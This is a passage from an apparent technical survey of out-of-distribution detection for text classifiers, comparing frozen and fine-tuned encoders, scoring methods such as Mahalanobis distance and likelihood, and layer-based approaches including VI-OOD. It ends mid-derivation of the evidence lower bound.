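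The frozen encoder had the highest unknown-request F1 in all nine settings. On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, it scored 86.5%, compared with 67.3% for ADB and 69.4% for DA-ADB. DA-ADB, from *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), is a successor to ADB that also changes the representation training. But the frozen encoder's F1 on known intents was lower than ADB's in eight of the nine settings. On CLINC150 with 75% known, it scored 66.3%, compared with 89.0% for ADB. Xu and colleagues blame the small language models that assign an intent after the boundary check, and suggest replacing them. The comparison favours their method because they used some out-of-scope requests to choose λ.

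Baseline results vary enough between papers to make small improvements hard to trust. The table shows the F1 on unknown requests that the ADB paper (2020), the pseudo-outlier paper (2021), *UniNL* (2022) and the MiniLM paper (2026) report for StackOverflow with 25% of classes known. Rejecting every request would give an F1 of about 86%.

| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
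| Maximum softmax probability | 13.0% | 22.6% | – | 11.7% |
| Large-margin cosine loss with local outlier factor | 49.3% | 38.9% | – | 36.9% |
| ADB | 90.9% | – | – | 91.0% |
| KNN-contrastive learning | – | – | 92.7% | 15.3% |

KNN-contrastive learning went from nearly the best method to one of the worst. A 77-point difference is too large to come from a random choice of classes, and a badly placed threshold is a more likely cause. ADB looks stable, but it is unclear whether Xu and colleagues reran the baselines or copied their scores, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation.

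In their ablation on StackOverflow, unknown-request F1 fell from 94.5% to 86.9% when they changed the models that come after the MiniLM boundary check, which is puzzling because only that check decides which requests to reject. F1 was much lower, at 45.0%, when they used SmolLM, a language model six times the size of MiniLM, at every stage. MiniLM was pre-trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, which is probably why it did so well without fine-tuning on the intents.

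## What fine-tuning helps and what it harms (2021 to 2023)

MiniLM's success without fine-tuning seems to contradict Podolskiy and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning is crucial for detection. Studies from 2021 to 2023 explain much of the disagreement. They tested new classes and new sources separately, and found that fine-tuning usually makes text from new classes easier to detect but text from new sources harder to detect.

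### Confidence against likelihood

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared two detectors of about the same size. One used the maximum softmax probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base classifier. The other used the language model GPT-2 small, after further training on the ID texts without their labels. For a text of T tokens, its score is

$$S_{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

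This score is the inverse of perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.1 however long the text is.

Background features affect the probability of the text but cancel out of the class probabilities, so Arora and colleagues expected each detector to do better on a different kind of shift. They tested 14 pairs of datasets. The table below gives the AUROC for seven of them, and its last column shows how much the classifier's accuracy changed on the OOD texts where the labels still apply.

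| ID data | OOD data | Softmax probability | Likelihood | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five news classes | Other news classes | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other Wikipedia classes | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB (longer film reviews) | 66.2% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| SNLI (inference) | RTE (inference) | 78.7% | 94.6% | −22.6 |
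| RTE | SNLI | 45.1% | 81.2% | +6.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | RTE | 76.5% | 68.0% | −8.3 |

Softmax probability performed better than likelihood on both pairs with new classes, while likelihood performed better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new source, all except MNLI against RTE. Likelihood also performed better in all 20 comparisons between different genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone calls, where softmax probability never exceeded 59.2%. The evidence on new classes is weaker because it comes from only two pairs.

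The softmax score looks better when accuracy is taken into account than it does from AUROC alone. Its AUROC was 76% to 86% on the five background-shift pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and 45% to 67% on the other seven. As Arora and colleagues point out, the score was therefore worst at detecting texts that the classifier classified about as accurately as in-distribution texts.

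They also trained a simple classifier on word counts from both ID and OOD texts, though a real detector could not train on OOD texts. It separated every background-shift pair with an AUROC of at least 96.7%, so the sources differ in vocabulary. On the news classes it reached only 72.0%, less than the softmax score, which used no OOD texts. New topics from the same news site are evidently hard to identify from single words.

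Likelihood can be higher for out-of-distribution text than for in-distribution text. One test set adds the phrase "and true is true" five times to each MNLI premise. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the altered texts scored higher than the originals, and the AUROC was 19.6%. The AUROC was 4.5% on pairs of sentences that are identical except that one word is replaced by its opposite. Softmax probability performed close to chance on both sets.

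### Pre-trained features without labels

Like a language model, distance from the average text can be used without class labels. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, measured this distance in every layer of a pre-trained encoder because they could not know in advance which layer would be useful. For each layer ℓ, they computed the squared Mahalanobis distance $M_\ell(x)$, using one mean and one covariance matrix for all the training texts because there are no classes.

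A base-size encoder has 12 layers of 768 numbers each, so this step replaces 9,216 numbers with 12 distances. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, then gives each layer a weight $w_\ell$. It accepts a text if the weighted sum of distances is at most R²:

$$\min_{w,R,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x_i) \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

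The terms $\xi_i$ let some of the n training texts fall outside the boundary, with a penalty set by ν. As written, the problem has a useless solution in which all the weights and R are zero. This satisfies every constraint without penalty but gives every text the same score, so the software presumably solved a slightly different problem.

The table gives AUROC on two tests. In the first, the ID texts are film-review sentences (SST) and the OOD texts come from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI. In the second, the OOD texts are CLINC150's out-of-scope requests.

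| Features | SST | CLINC150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, best single layer | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| RoBERTa, best single layer | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary (Euclidean) distances from all layers | 99.5% | 56.9% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distances from all layers | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| The same, after fine-tuning without labels | 99.9% | 84.4% |

The top layer was the best single layer for film reviews, while lower or middle layers were best for CLINC150. Rescaling by the covariance had little effect on film reviews but added 22 points on CLINC150, where the differences are subtler.

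The last row combines two kinds of training that use no class labels. Xu and colleagues first trained the encoder to predict hidden words in the ID texts, then to tell ID texts from sentences in Wikipedia and books. Both steps improved detection, so whether changing an encoder's weights harms it depends on the training objective. But the result, 84.4%, is still far below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues got on the same dataset by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the intent labels. One request that the label-free detector accepted was "what oil is best for chicken", which is close to CLINC150's recipe intents.

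### The same encoder, frozen and fine-tuned

Xu and colleagues used distances directly on a pre-trained language model two years before Uppaal and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to do so. Uppaal and colleagues added a direct comparison between the unmodified RoBERTa-base and three versions fine-tuned for ten epochs. One used cross-entropy alone. Another first continued RoBERTa's hidden-word training on the ID texts, and the third added the supervised contrastive loss to cross-entropy. The table shows FAR95 with the Mahalanobis score.

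| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Hidden words first | With contrastive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 0.0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
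| News classes | Held-out news classes | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% |

With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, the frozen encoder accepted no text from six of the seven OOD datasets. This result is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that pre-trained models are "near perfect". The paper classifies these dataset pairs as semantic shift, but they are cross-task tests.

The order reverses in the last row. When the OOD texts were news headlines from the same site in classes such as sport, travel and weddings, the frozen encoder accepted 93.9% of them, close to the 95% that a random score would accept. On the frozen features, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 55.0% for the Mahalanobis score, so the features do hold some information about the new topics. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 92.5%. The split was not especially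 hard, because Uppaal and colleagues kept similar classes, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of it.

### One cluster per source, or one per class

The geometry of the two encoders explains the reversal fairly well. Uppaal and colleagues found that in the frozen encoder, the class means of 20 Newsgroups were on average only 1.5° apart, while texts lay an average of 4.3° from the mean of their own class. The 20 subjects therefore overlapped almost completely in one narrow cluster. Film reviews and inference sentences formed narrow clusters elsewhere, so they could easily be rejected by their distance score.

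After one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the single cluster had split into 20 separate ones. The class means were 91° apart, and texts lay about 20° from their own class mean. An OOD text now lands among these clusters, often near the class it most resembles, and is harder to tell from an ID text at the edge of its class.

The single cluster made held-out news classes hard to detect, because headlines about weddings, for example, lay inside it along with headlines from the known classes. Uppaal and colleagues found that OOD headlines were 0.1° farther from their nearest class mean than ID headlines were in the frozen encoder, and about 12° farther after one epoch of cross-entropy training. Training the encoder to separate some news topics apparently also strengthened features that separate others.

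### Stopping early, or training only the output layer

A frozen encoder can't classify texts by itself, so as a compromise Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending fine-tuning before detection gets much worse. The table tracks the cross-entropy version, again with the Mahalanobis score.

| ID and OOD data | Accuracy after 1 epoch | Accuracy after 10 | FAR95 frozen | FAR95 after 1 epoch | FAR95 after 10 |
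| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 79.1% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| News, held-out news | 74.5% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 47.9% |

Early stopping is clearly right for IMDB, where accuracy levelled off after one epoch and the remaining nine only made detection worse. On 20 Newsgroups, it lowers FAR95 by about 6 points but also lowers accuracy by nearly 7, and most of the damage to detection happens in the first epoch. On news, it makes both accuracy and FAR95 worse. Early stopping therefore suits tasks that an encoder learns quickly, but even on IMDB, FAR95 after one epoch was 25 points higher than with the frozen encoder.

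The other compromise is linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the encoder frozen. This would preserve all of the encoder's ability to detect new sources. On 20 Newsgroups, however, the linear classifier was only 61% accurate after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. The gap is expected given the angles, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries and the classes overlap heavily along the directions in which their means differ. Slow training may also explain part of the gap, because separating vectors that differ by a degree or two requires very large weights.

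The choice of vector may also matter. Uppaal and colleagues used the vector for RoBERTa's opening marker, the equivalent of BERT's CLS. Xu and colleagues found that this marker's vector was usually better for detection in BERT than in RoBERTa. They suggest this is because BERT is also pre-trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, which trains the marker directly.

### The trade-off on eight pairs

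Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on four dataset pairs for background shift and four for held-out classes, a stronger basis for a general rule than one pair of each. They averaged the results over five random seeds. For background shift, they used film reviews and toxic comments, with the comments taken from Twitter and from Wikipedia discussions (the Jigsaw dataset). The table shows FAR95 with the Mahalanobis score. Its last column shows GNOME, their combination of the frozen and fine-tuned scores.

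| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| **Average, new source** | | **29.9%** | **81.0%** | **36.9%** |
| News Category | Held-out classes | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AG News | Held-out classes | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
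| ROSTD | Unknown requests | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| **Average, new class** | | **70.7%** | **33.9%** | **36.1%** |

The frozen encoder was better on all four pairs with a new source, and the fine-tuned encoder was better on all four with a new class. The nearest-neighbour score gave the same pattern, so the trade-off isn't specific to one scoring formula.

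Results vary widely around these averages, though. Fine-tuning makes unknown requests to dialogue systems fairly easy to catch, but the fine-tuned encoder still accepted about 60% of headlines from new classes. The frozen encoder almost never missed a film review from the wrong source, but it missed 44% of the toxicity texts in one direction and 74% in the other.

### What the encoder loses

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general features of a text that are unrelated to its class. To test this, they saved the encoder at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2. At each point, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the representation how long the sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

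As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on film reviews tended to rise, while both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for rejecting IMDB reviews fell. The loss of length information may explain the falling AUROC, since an average IMDB review has 230 tokens and an average SST-2 sentence has 19. The correlation doesn't prove this, however, because many other properties of the encoder also change during training.

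They therefore tried to protect the pre-trained features during fine-tuning. An optimiser designed to limit forgetting cut the average FAR95 on new sources from 81.0% to only 78.4%. Making the output layer learn ten times faster than the encoder cut it to 76.2%. Training the output layer alone first, and then the whole network, cut it to 60.3%, but raised FAR95 on new classes from 33.9% to 41.6%, losing part of what fine-tuning had gained. These results support the explanation but don't settle it. Even the best of the three methods missed twice as many texts from new sources as the frozen encoder did.

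### Using both encoders

GNOME avoids the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the encoder next to the fine-tuned one. It computes the Mahalanobis distance $MD$ of a text in each, standardises the two distances and averages them:

$$S_{GNOME}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{MD_{pre}(x)-\mu_{pre}}{\sigma_{pre}} + \frac{MD_{ft}(x)-\mu_{ft}}{\sigma_{ft}}\right)$$

The subscripts mean "pre-trained" and "fine-tuned", and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over ID validation texts. Suppose frozen distances average 800 with a standard deviation of 100, and fine-tuned distances average 600 with a standard deviation of 200. A review from a new source might have a frozen distance of 1,400 and a fine-tuned distance of 600, while a request with a new intent might have distances of 800 and 1,800. Each text is six standard deviations above the mean on one distance and at the mean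 on the other, so both have an average score of 3 and the detector can reject both.

Averaging the two distances can miss texts that are less obviously OOD. If the standardised distances were independent and Gaussian, 95% of ID texts would lie below 1.64 on either one and below 1.16 on their average. A text that is 2 standard deviations above the mean in the frozen encoder and at the mean in the fine-tuned one has an average of 1, so GNOME accepts it, although the frozen score alone would have rejected it. This may be why GNOME did worse than the frozen encoder on the toxicity data, where the shift is less extreme than between SST-2 and IMDB.

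GNOME's average FAR95 over all eight pairs was 36.5%. The best earlier method on this benchmark was the margin loss with a Mahalanobis score, at 44.6%, followed by the frozen nearest-neighbour score at 46.3%. GNOME also had the lowest average on cross-task tests, 13.0% compared with 17.9% for the frozen encoder alone. It is a compromise between two methods that each suit one kind of shift, and a developer who knows which kind to expect will usually do better with one of them.

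Standardising reduced FAR95 on new sources from 44.0% to 36.9%, but raised it by about 3 points on new classes. The two copies also have to contain different information, because running more than one network doesn't produce the gain by itself. Averaging the scores of two fine-tuned encoders left FAR95 at 56.1%, and averaging five only reduced it to 55.4%.

### How much of "near perfect" is text length

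The texts in 20 Newsgroups average 289 tokens. In the experiments of Uppaal and colleagues, the frozen encoder rejected six datasets perfectly. Chen and colleagues publish statistics for five of these, with average lengths between 9 and 48 tokens. The encoder made errors only on IMDB, the one other collection of long texts. A detector that just counted tokens would probably have done very well on the other six.

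Arora and colleagues nearly ran that test by accident. When they summed the log-probabilities of a text's tokens instead of averaging them, short texts got higher scores because they had fewer terms. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, the AUROC was close to 0%, which means the score ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing it would make it nearly perfect, so length alone must separate almost all of these reviews.

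Frozen features do much worse when text length is less useful for telling OOD data from ID data. With SST-2 as ID data, Chen and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups and five collections of short texts, averaging 10 to 48 tokens, as OOD data. The frozen encoder's average FAR95 was 35.8%, compared with 0.01% when 20 Newsgroups was the ID dataset. The margin loss did better, at 29.4%.

Length can't be the whole explanation, however. In the SST experiment by Xu and colleagues, the OOD texts included SNLI and Multi30K sentences, which are about as short as the film-review sentences. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.8% over four OOD datasets with 500 texts each, so its AUROC on each one must have been at least 99.2%. It averaged the token vectors in each of the 12 layers and combined the layers, whereas Chen and colleagues used only the marker's vector from the last layer. A frozen encoder can evidently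 contain the necessary differences in layers or token vectors that a detector doesn't use.

The size of the trade-off also depends on how the text's vector is taken from the encoder. When Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers instead of using the marker's vector, the frozen encoder's FAR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on new classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on new sources. Fine-tuning's advantage on new classes shrank from 37 points to 14, so some of the frozen encoder's apparent weakness there came from using the marker's vector.

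A larger encoder did not help. With the marker's vector, frozen RoBERTa-large had a FAR95 of 58.7% on new sources and 83.6% on new classes, both much worse than RoBERTa-base. Frozen BERT-base had 60.6% and 75.0%. Uppaal and colleagues tested only RoBERTa-base, which was the best of the three. After fine-tuning, the encoders performed almost the same, with FAR95 between 81% and 85% on new sources and between 33% and 35% on new classes. Fine-tuning consistently harmed detection on new sources, although the quality of the frozen features varied across encoders.

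### Later checks

In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) returned to detection without class labels. They reran the method of Xu and colleagues with BERT and compared it with GPT-2 small, using likelihood as the score. They trained two copies of GPT-2 on the ID texts, one starting from its pre-trained weights and the other from random weights. The table gives AUROC.

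| Method | CLINC150 | SST | ROSTD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances from all layers of BERT, after hidden-word training | 77.5% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-2, pre-trained and then fine-tuned | 89.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% |

Pre-training made likelihood slightly worse on all three. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's pre-training text may have included some of the OOD examples, which would make them easy to predict. For CLINC150 and ROSTD, similar sentences in that text are a more likely cause than the examples themselves, because people wrote the unknown requests specifically for these datasets, which appeared in the same year as GPT-2. Wu and colleagues' method, which trains a new model from scratch to imitate the fine-tuned one, did a little better than either, with 92.5% on CLINC150.

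Wu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the neat division between confidence and likelihood. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the same GPT-2 model on CLINC150 and got an AUROC of 50.5%, no better than guessing, while Wu and colleagues got 89.8%. On ROSTD, the two figures were 85.1% and 98.7%. The amount of training may explain the gap. Wu and colleagues trained for five epochs, while Chen and colleagues followed the implementation of Arora and colleagues, who trained for only one, which is little training when the data is 15,000 very short requests. Likelihood may therefore be better at finding new classes than the earlier comparisons suggested, at least when the requests are short and the model has learned the known ones thoroughly.

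A more recent result in favour of frozen features comes from a different task, deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Here the unfamiliar texts come from generators absent from training, and the system should still label them correctly instead of rejecting them. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, trained a simple classifier on frozen features with about 25 labelled examples per class. The classifier's AUROC on unseen generators was 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for a detector fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts.

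The frozen features did not perform better when both systems learned from the same data. Their AUROC was 75.2%, and full fine-tuning did better on four of the five encoders tested, so the small classifier's lead presumably came partly from its choice of examples. Smirnov also split the fine-tuned detector's signal into a part present before fine-tuning and a part added by it. On unseen generators, the older part had an AUROC of 72% to 86%, and the added part only 55% to 60%. The older part mainly reflects how predictable a text is, and it also led the detector to mistake formal human essays for machine-written ones.

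## Hidden layers and the VI-OOD objective (2022 to 2024)

GNOME runs a second, frozen encoder alongside the fine-tuned one to recover information that fine-tuning loses. From 2022, several groups looked for the same information in the hidden layers of the fine-tuned encoder, which takes less computation than running a second one. RoBERTa-large computes a new set of vectors for a text at each of its 24 layers, but detectors normally use only the last set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) compared representations before and after fine-tuning and found that the upper layers changed far more than the lower ones. Features that fine-tuning removes from the upper layers may therefore survive in the lower ones.

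### Adding up the layers

The simplest way to use the hidden layers is to compute an OOD score at each one and add the scores. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, tried this with BERT-base on requests to dialogue systems. The table shows FAR95 with cosine similarity, with their method, LaCL, in the last column.

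| ID requests | OOD requests | Cross-entropy, last layer | Cross-entropy, sum of layers | LaCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | SNIPS | 27.1% | 11.5% | 8.1% |
| CLINC150 | BANKING77 | 13.1% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| CLINC150 | Its own out-of-scope requests | 12.1% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Half of CLINC150's intents | The other half | 39.0% | 37.2% | 26.6% |
| Half of BANKING77's intents | The other half | 55.6% | 52.5% | 35.7% |

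Summing the scores more than halved FAR95 when the unknown requests came from SNIPS, but lowered it by only two or three points when they came from held-out intents. With the Mahalanobis score, summing worsened FAR95 on held-out banking intents from 56.2% to 60.5%. Cho and colleagues also found that the best single layer, usually one near the top of the network, often beat the sum on held-out intents.

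LaCL combines the layers during training instead. A small network compresses each of BERT's 12 layer vectors to 64 numbers and joins them into one representation z of 768 numbers. The supervised contrastive loss then acts on z, so every layer contributes to it directly. A second loss discourages neighbouring layers from repeating each other. If $c^l_{b,d}$ is the d-th number in layer l's compressed vector for text b, the correlation between neighbouring layers over a batch is

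$$\mathrm{cor}^d_{l,l+1} = \frac{\sum_b c^l_{b,d}\, c^{l+1}_{b,d}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (c^l_{b,d})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (c^{l+1}_{b,d})^2}}$$

and the full loss adds up every correlation of at least 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LaCL} = \mathcal{L}_{scl} + \sum_l \;\sum_{d:\, \mathrm{cor}^d_{l,l+1} \ge 0.5} \mathrm{cor}^d_{l,l+1}$$

Most of LaCL's improvement came from contrastive training rather than the hidden layers. In an ablation on the banking split, contrastive training alone cut FAR95 from 55.4% to 39.6%. Joining the layers lowered it to 37.6%, and adding the correlation loss lowered it to 35.1%. When the researchers used only the upper six layers, FAR95 rose to between 37% and 39%, so the lower layers did contribute something.

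The extra layers also did not stop the encoder from relying on single words. LaCL assigned the request "what oil is best for chicken" to the intent for changing a car's oil. The label-free detector of Xu and colleagues had also misjudged this request.

### Averages and profiles

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, averaged the layers' vectors before computing a single score. Their detector, TRUSTED, replaces Mahalanobis distance with a measure called data depth, which needs no Gaussian assumption. It draws n random directions and checks how central the text is along each one:

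$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \min\{F_k(x),\, 1-F_k(x)\}$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the share of the predicted class's training texts that lie at or below x along direction k. A text in the middle of its class scores close to 0.5, and a text beyond all of the class's training texts along every direction scores 0.

The table gives AUROC on the cross-task benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, averaged over 1,440 combinations of dataset, encoder, random seed and training length.

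| Score | Last layer | All layers joined end to end | Average of all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 93.8% | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| Data depth | 92.6% | 96.1% | 97.0% |

Averaging improved detection with one score but made it much worse with the Mahalanobis score. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the averaged vectors no longer form the Gaussian clusters that the Mahalanobis score assumes.

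TRUSTED's lead did not survive a broader test. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) used 27 datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes, and the same combination of averaged layers and depth had an AUROC of only 74%. The study keeps the layers separate for longer. It computes a score at every layer, treats the list of scores as a profile of the text, and uses an anomaly detector to compare that profile with those of the training texts. (Xu and colleagues had done something similar in 2021 with their one-class support vector machine, but without class labels.)

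With cosine similarity, the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 92%, averaging the scores across layers gave 93%, and comparing profiles gave 99%. With Mahalanobis distance, the last layer gave 92%, the average 74%, and the best profile method 94%. The average may fail here because, as Cho and colleagues point out, Mahalanobis distances have no fixed range, whereas cosines always lie between −1 and 1. One layer with large distances can therefore dominate the average. A profile detector avoids this by learning what is normal at each layer.

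The best profile method beat an oracle that chose the best single layer for each test, so the layers must hold partly different information. But the tests took in-distribution and out-of-distribution text from different datasets, so they provide little evidence about detecting new classes from a familiar source.

### Changes between layers

Jelenić and colleagues looked at how a representation changes from one layer to the next. Their method, BLOOD, rests on the hypothesis that training smooths these changes for ID texts and leaves them rougher for OOD texts. To measure roughness, it asks how strongly a tiny change in the vector $h_l$ would alter the next vector, $h_{l+1}$:

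$$\phi_l(x) = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial (h_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2$$

A step that doubled one feature and halved another would score 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Computing every derivative would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors. The method needs no training data, so a developer can use it with a downloaded classifier that was trained on private texts.

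The table shows AUROC for the last step between layers. The new-class test used half of the subjects in 20 Newsgroups as OOD data, and the new-source test gave Yelp reviews to classifiers trained on film reviews.

| Encoder | Shift | BLOOD | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | New classes | 61.6% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa | New source | 62.7% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
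| ELECTRA | New classes | 62.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| ELECTRA | New source | 59.4% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

BLOOD was the best of the three at detecting a new source and the worst at detecting new classes, though none of its results here were good. When the OOD texts were sentences from a large general corpus, BLOOD usually beat other methods that need no training data, but the Mahalanobis score beat BLOOD in 15 of 16 set-ups.

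The hypothesis held only in part. Fine-tuning changed the representations of both ID and OOD texts, and in most set-ups it moved those of ID texts more. For RoBERTa on the harder classification tasks, the difference disappeared or reversed, and training seems to have made the changes between layers rougher for OOD texts.

### VI-OOD's pilot study

Zhan, Liu and Wu began VI-OOD with a layer-by-layer test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with cross-entropy and used 20 Newsgroups as OOD data. At each of the 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, they computed the maximum softmax probability, energy, cosine and Mahalanobis scores. All four scores performed best somewhere in layers 9 to 13, and about equally well there. The softmax score performed much worse at the last layer than at layer 13.

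Zhan and colleagues infer from this that the hidden states contain information that is redundant for classification but crucial for detection. The evidence is weak for such a general claim, because it comes from one pair of datasets, and the two differ greatly in text length. The middle layers may simply have kept the length information that Chen and colleagues saw fading from the last layer during training on SST-2. Cho and colleagues found that upper layers tended to do better on held-out intents, where length is little help.

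The possible gain in AUROC was also limited. *Transformer-Based Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhan, 2023), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, lists last-layer results for this pair of datasets. AUROC was 96.6% with Mahalanobis distance, 93.3% with cosine similarity and 92.6% with the other two scores. Hidden layers could therefore have added at most 3.4 points with Mahalanobis distance and 7.4 with the other two scores. FAR95 had more room to improve, at 23.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 61.2% for softmax probability.

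The paper also doesn't explain how class probabilities were obtained at layer 13, which has no output layer of its own, so it is unclear what the softmax and energy scores mean there.

### The argument for modelling the text

Zhan and colleagues respond to the pilot study by changing the training so that the final representation keeps more information, rather than by reading the middle layers directly as the earlier methods do. They argue that maximising p(y|x) keeps only information about the label, that some of the discarded information would help detection, and that maximising p(x,y) retains it.

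They support the claim about labels with information theory. The mutual information I(Z;Y) measures how much the representation Z reveals about the label Y, and cross-entropy training in effect maximises it. But a high I(Z;Y) does not limit what else Z contains. An encoder that copied the text perfectly would reach the highest possible value, because the copy would keep all the text's information about the label. The formula therefore shows that training neither rewards nor penalises keeping other information, which is weaker than showing that training removes it.

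Experiments suggest that some removal happens. Chen and colleagues' probes became less accurate as fine-tuning continued. Colombo and colleagues saved classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps, but detection generally kept getting worse, except when the Mahalanobis score was used with RoBERTa.

Zhan and colleagues cite Kamoi and Kobayashi as evidence that the dropped information is useful. In that work, the feature directions that best revealed photographs of house numbers were ones an image classifier barely needed for classification. This shows that such information can help. However, the classifier was trained only on labels and its features still contained those directions, so the experiment also counts against the claim that training on p(y|x) keeps only label information.

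They also cite Uppaal and colleagues' finding that detection gets worse during fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning mostly harms detection of text from new sources and helps with new classes, so the information it loses is most likely to be useful against new sources. It may be of little use to a bank whose customers ask about unsupported banking services, since those questions are new classes.

The case for the joint probability starts from a simple identity:

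$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Cross-entropy optimizes only the first term. The second term measures how well the model describes the text itself, so training on both encourages the representation to keep topic, style and length. But this effect is stronger for features that help more to describe ID texts. A feature that hardly varies among them adds almost nothing to the second term, even if it would make an OOD text easy to detect.

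VI-OOD's better detection results are the direct evidence that the joint objective retains useful information. However, the paper reports no ablation that removes one loss term at a time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from describing the text and how much from other effects of the new training.

### Deriving the bound

Zhan and colleagues assume that a hidden variable z, the representation, lies behind both the text and its label. The joint probability is then a sum over every value z could take:

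$$\log p(x,y) = \log \int p(y \mid z)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

A second assumption is that the label depends on the text x only through the representation z, so the factor p(y|z) does not contain x. This fits a classifier whose output layer takes only z as input.

Nobody can compute this integral for a neural network, since z has hundreds of dimensions. The standard solution, from work on variational autoencoders, is to train an encoder q(z|x) that proposes plausible values of z for each text. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged but turns it into an average over those proposals:

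$$\log p(x,y) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y \mid z)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. (The numbers 1 and 9 average 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, while their logarithms average 1.10.) Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound, and splitting it into parts gives the training objective, called the evidence lower bound:

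$$\mathcal{L}_{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y \mid z)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

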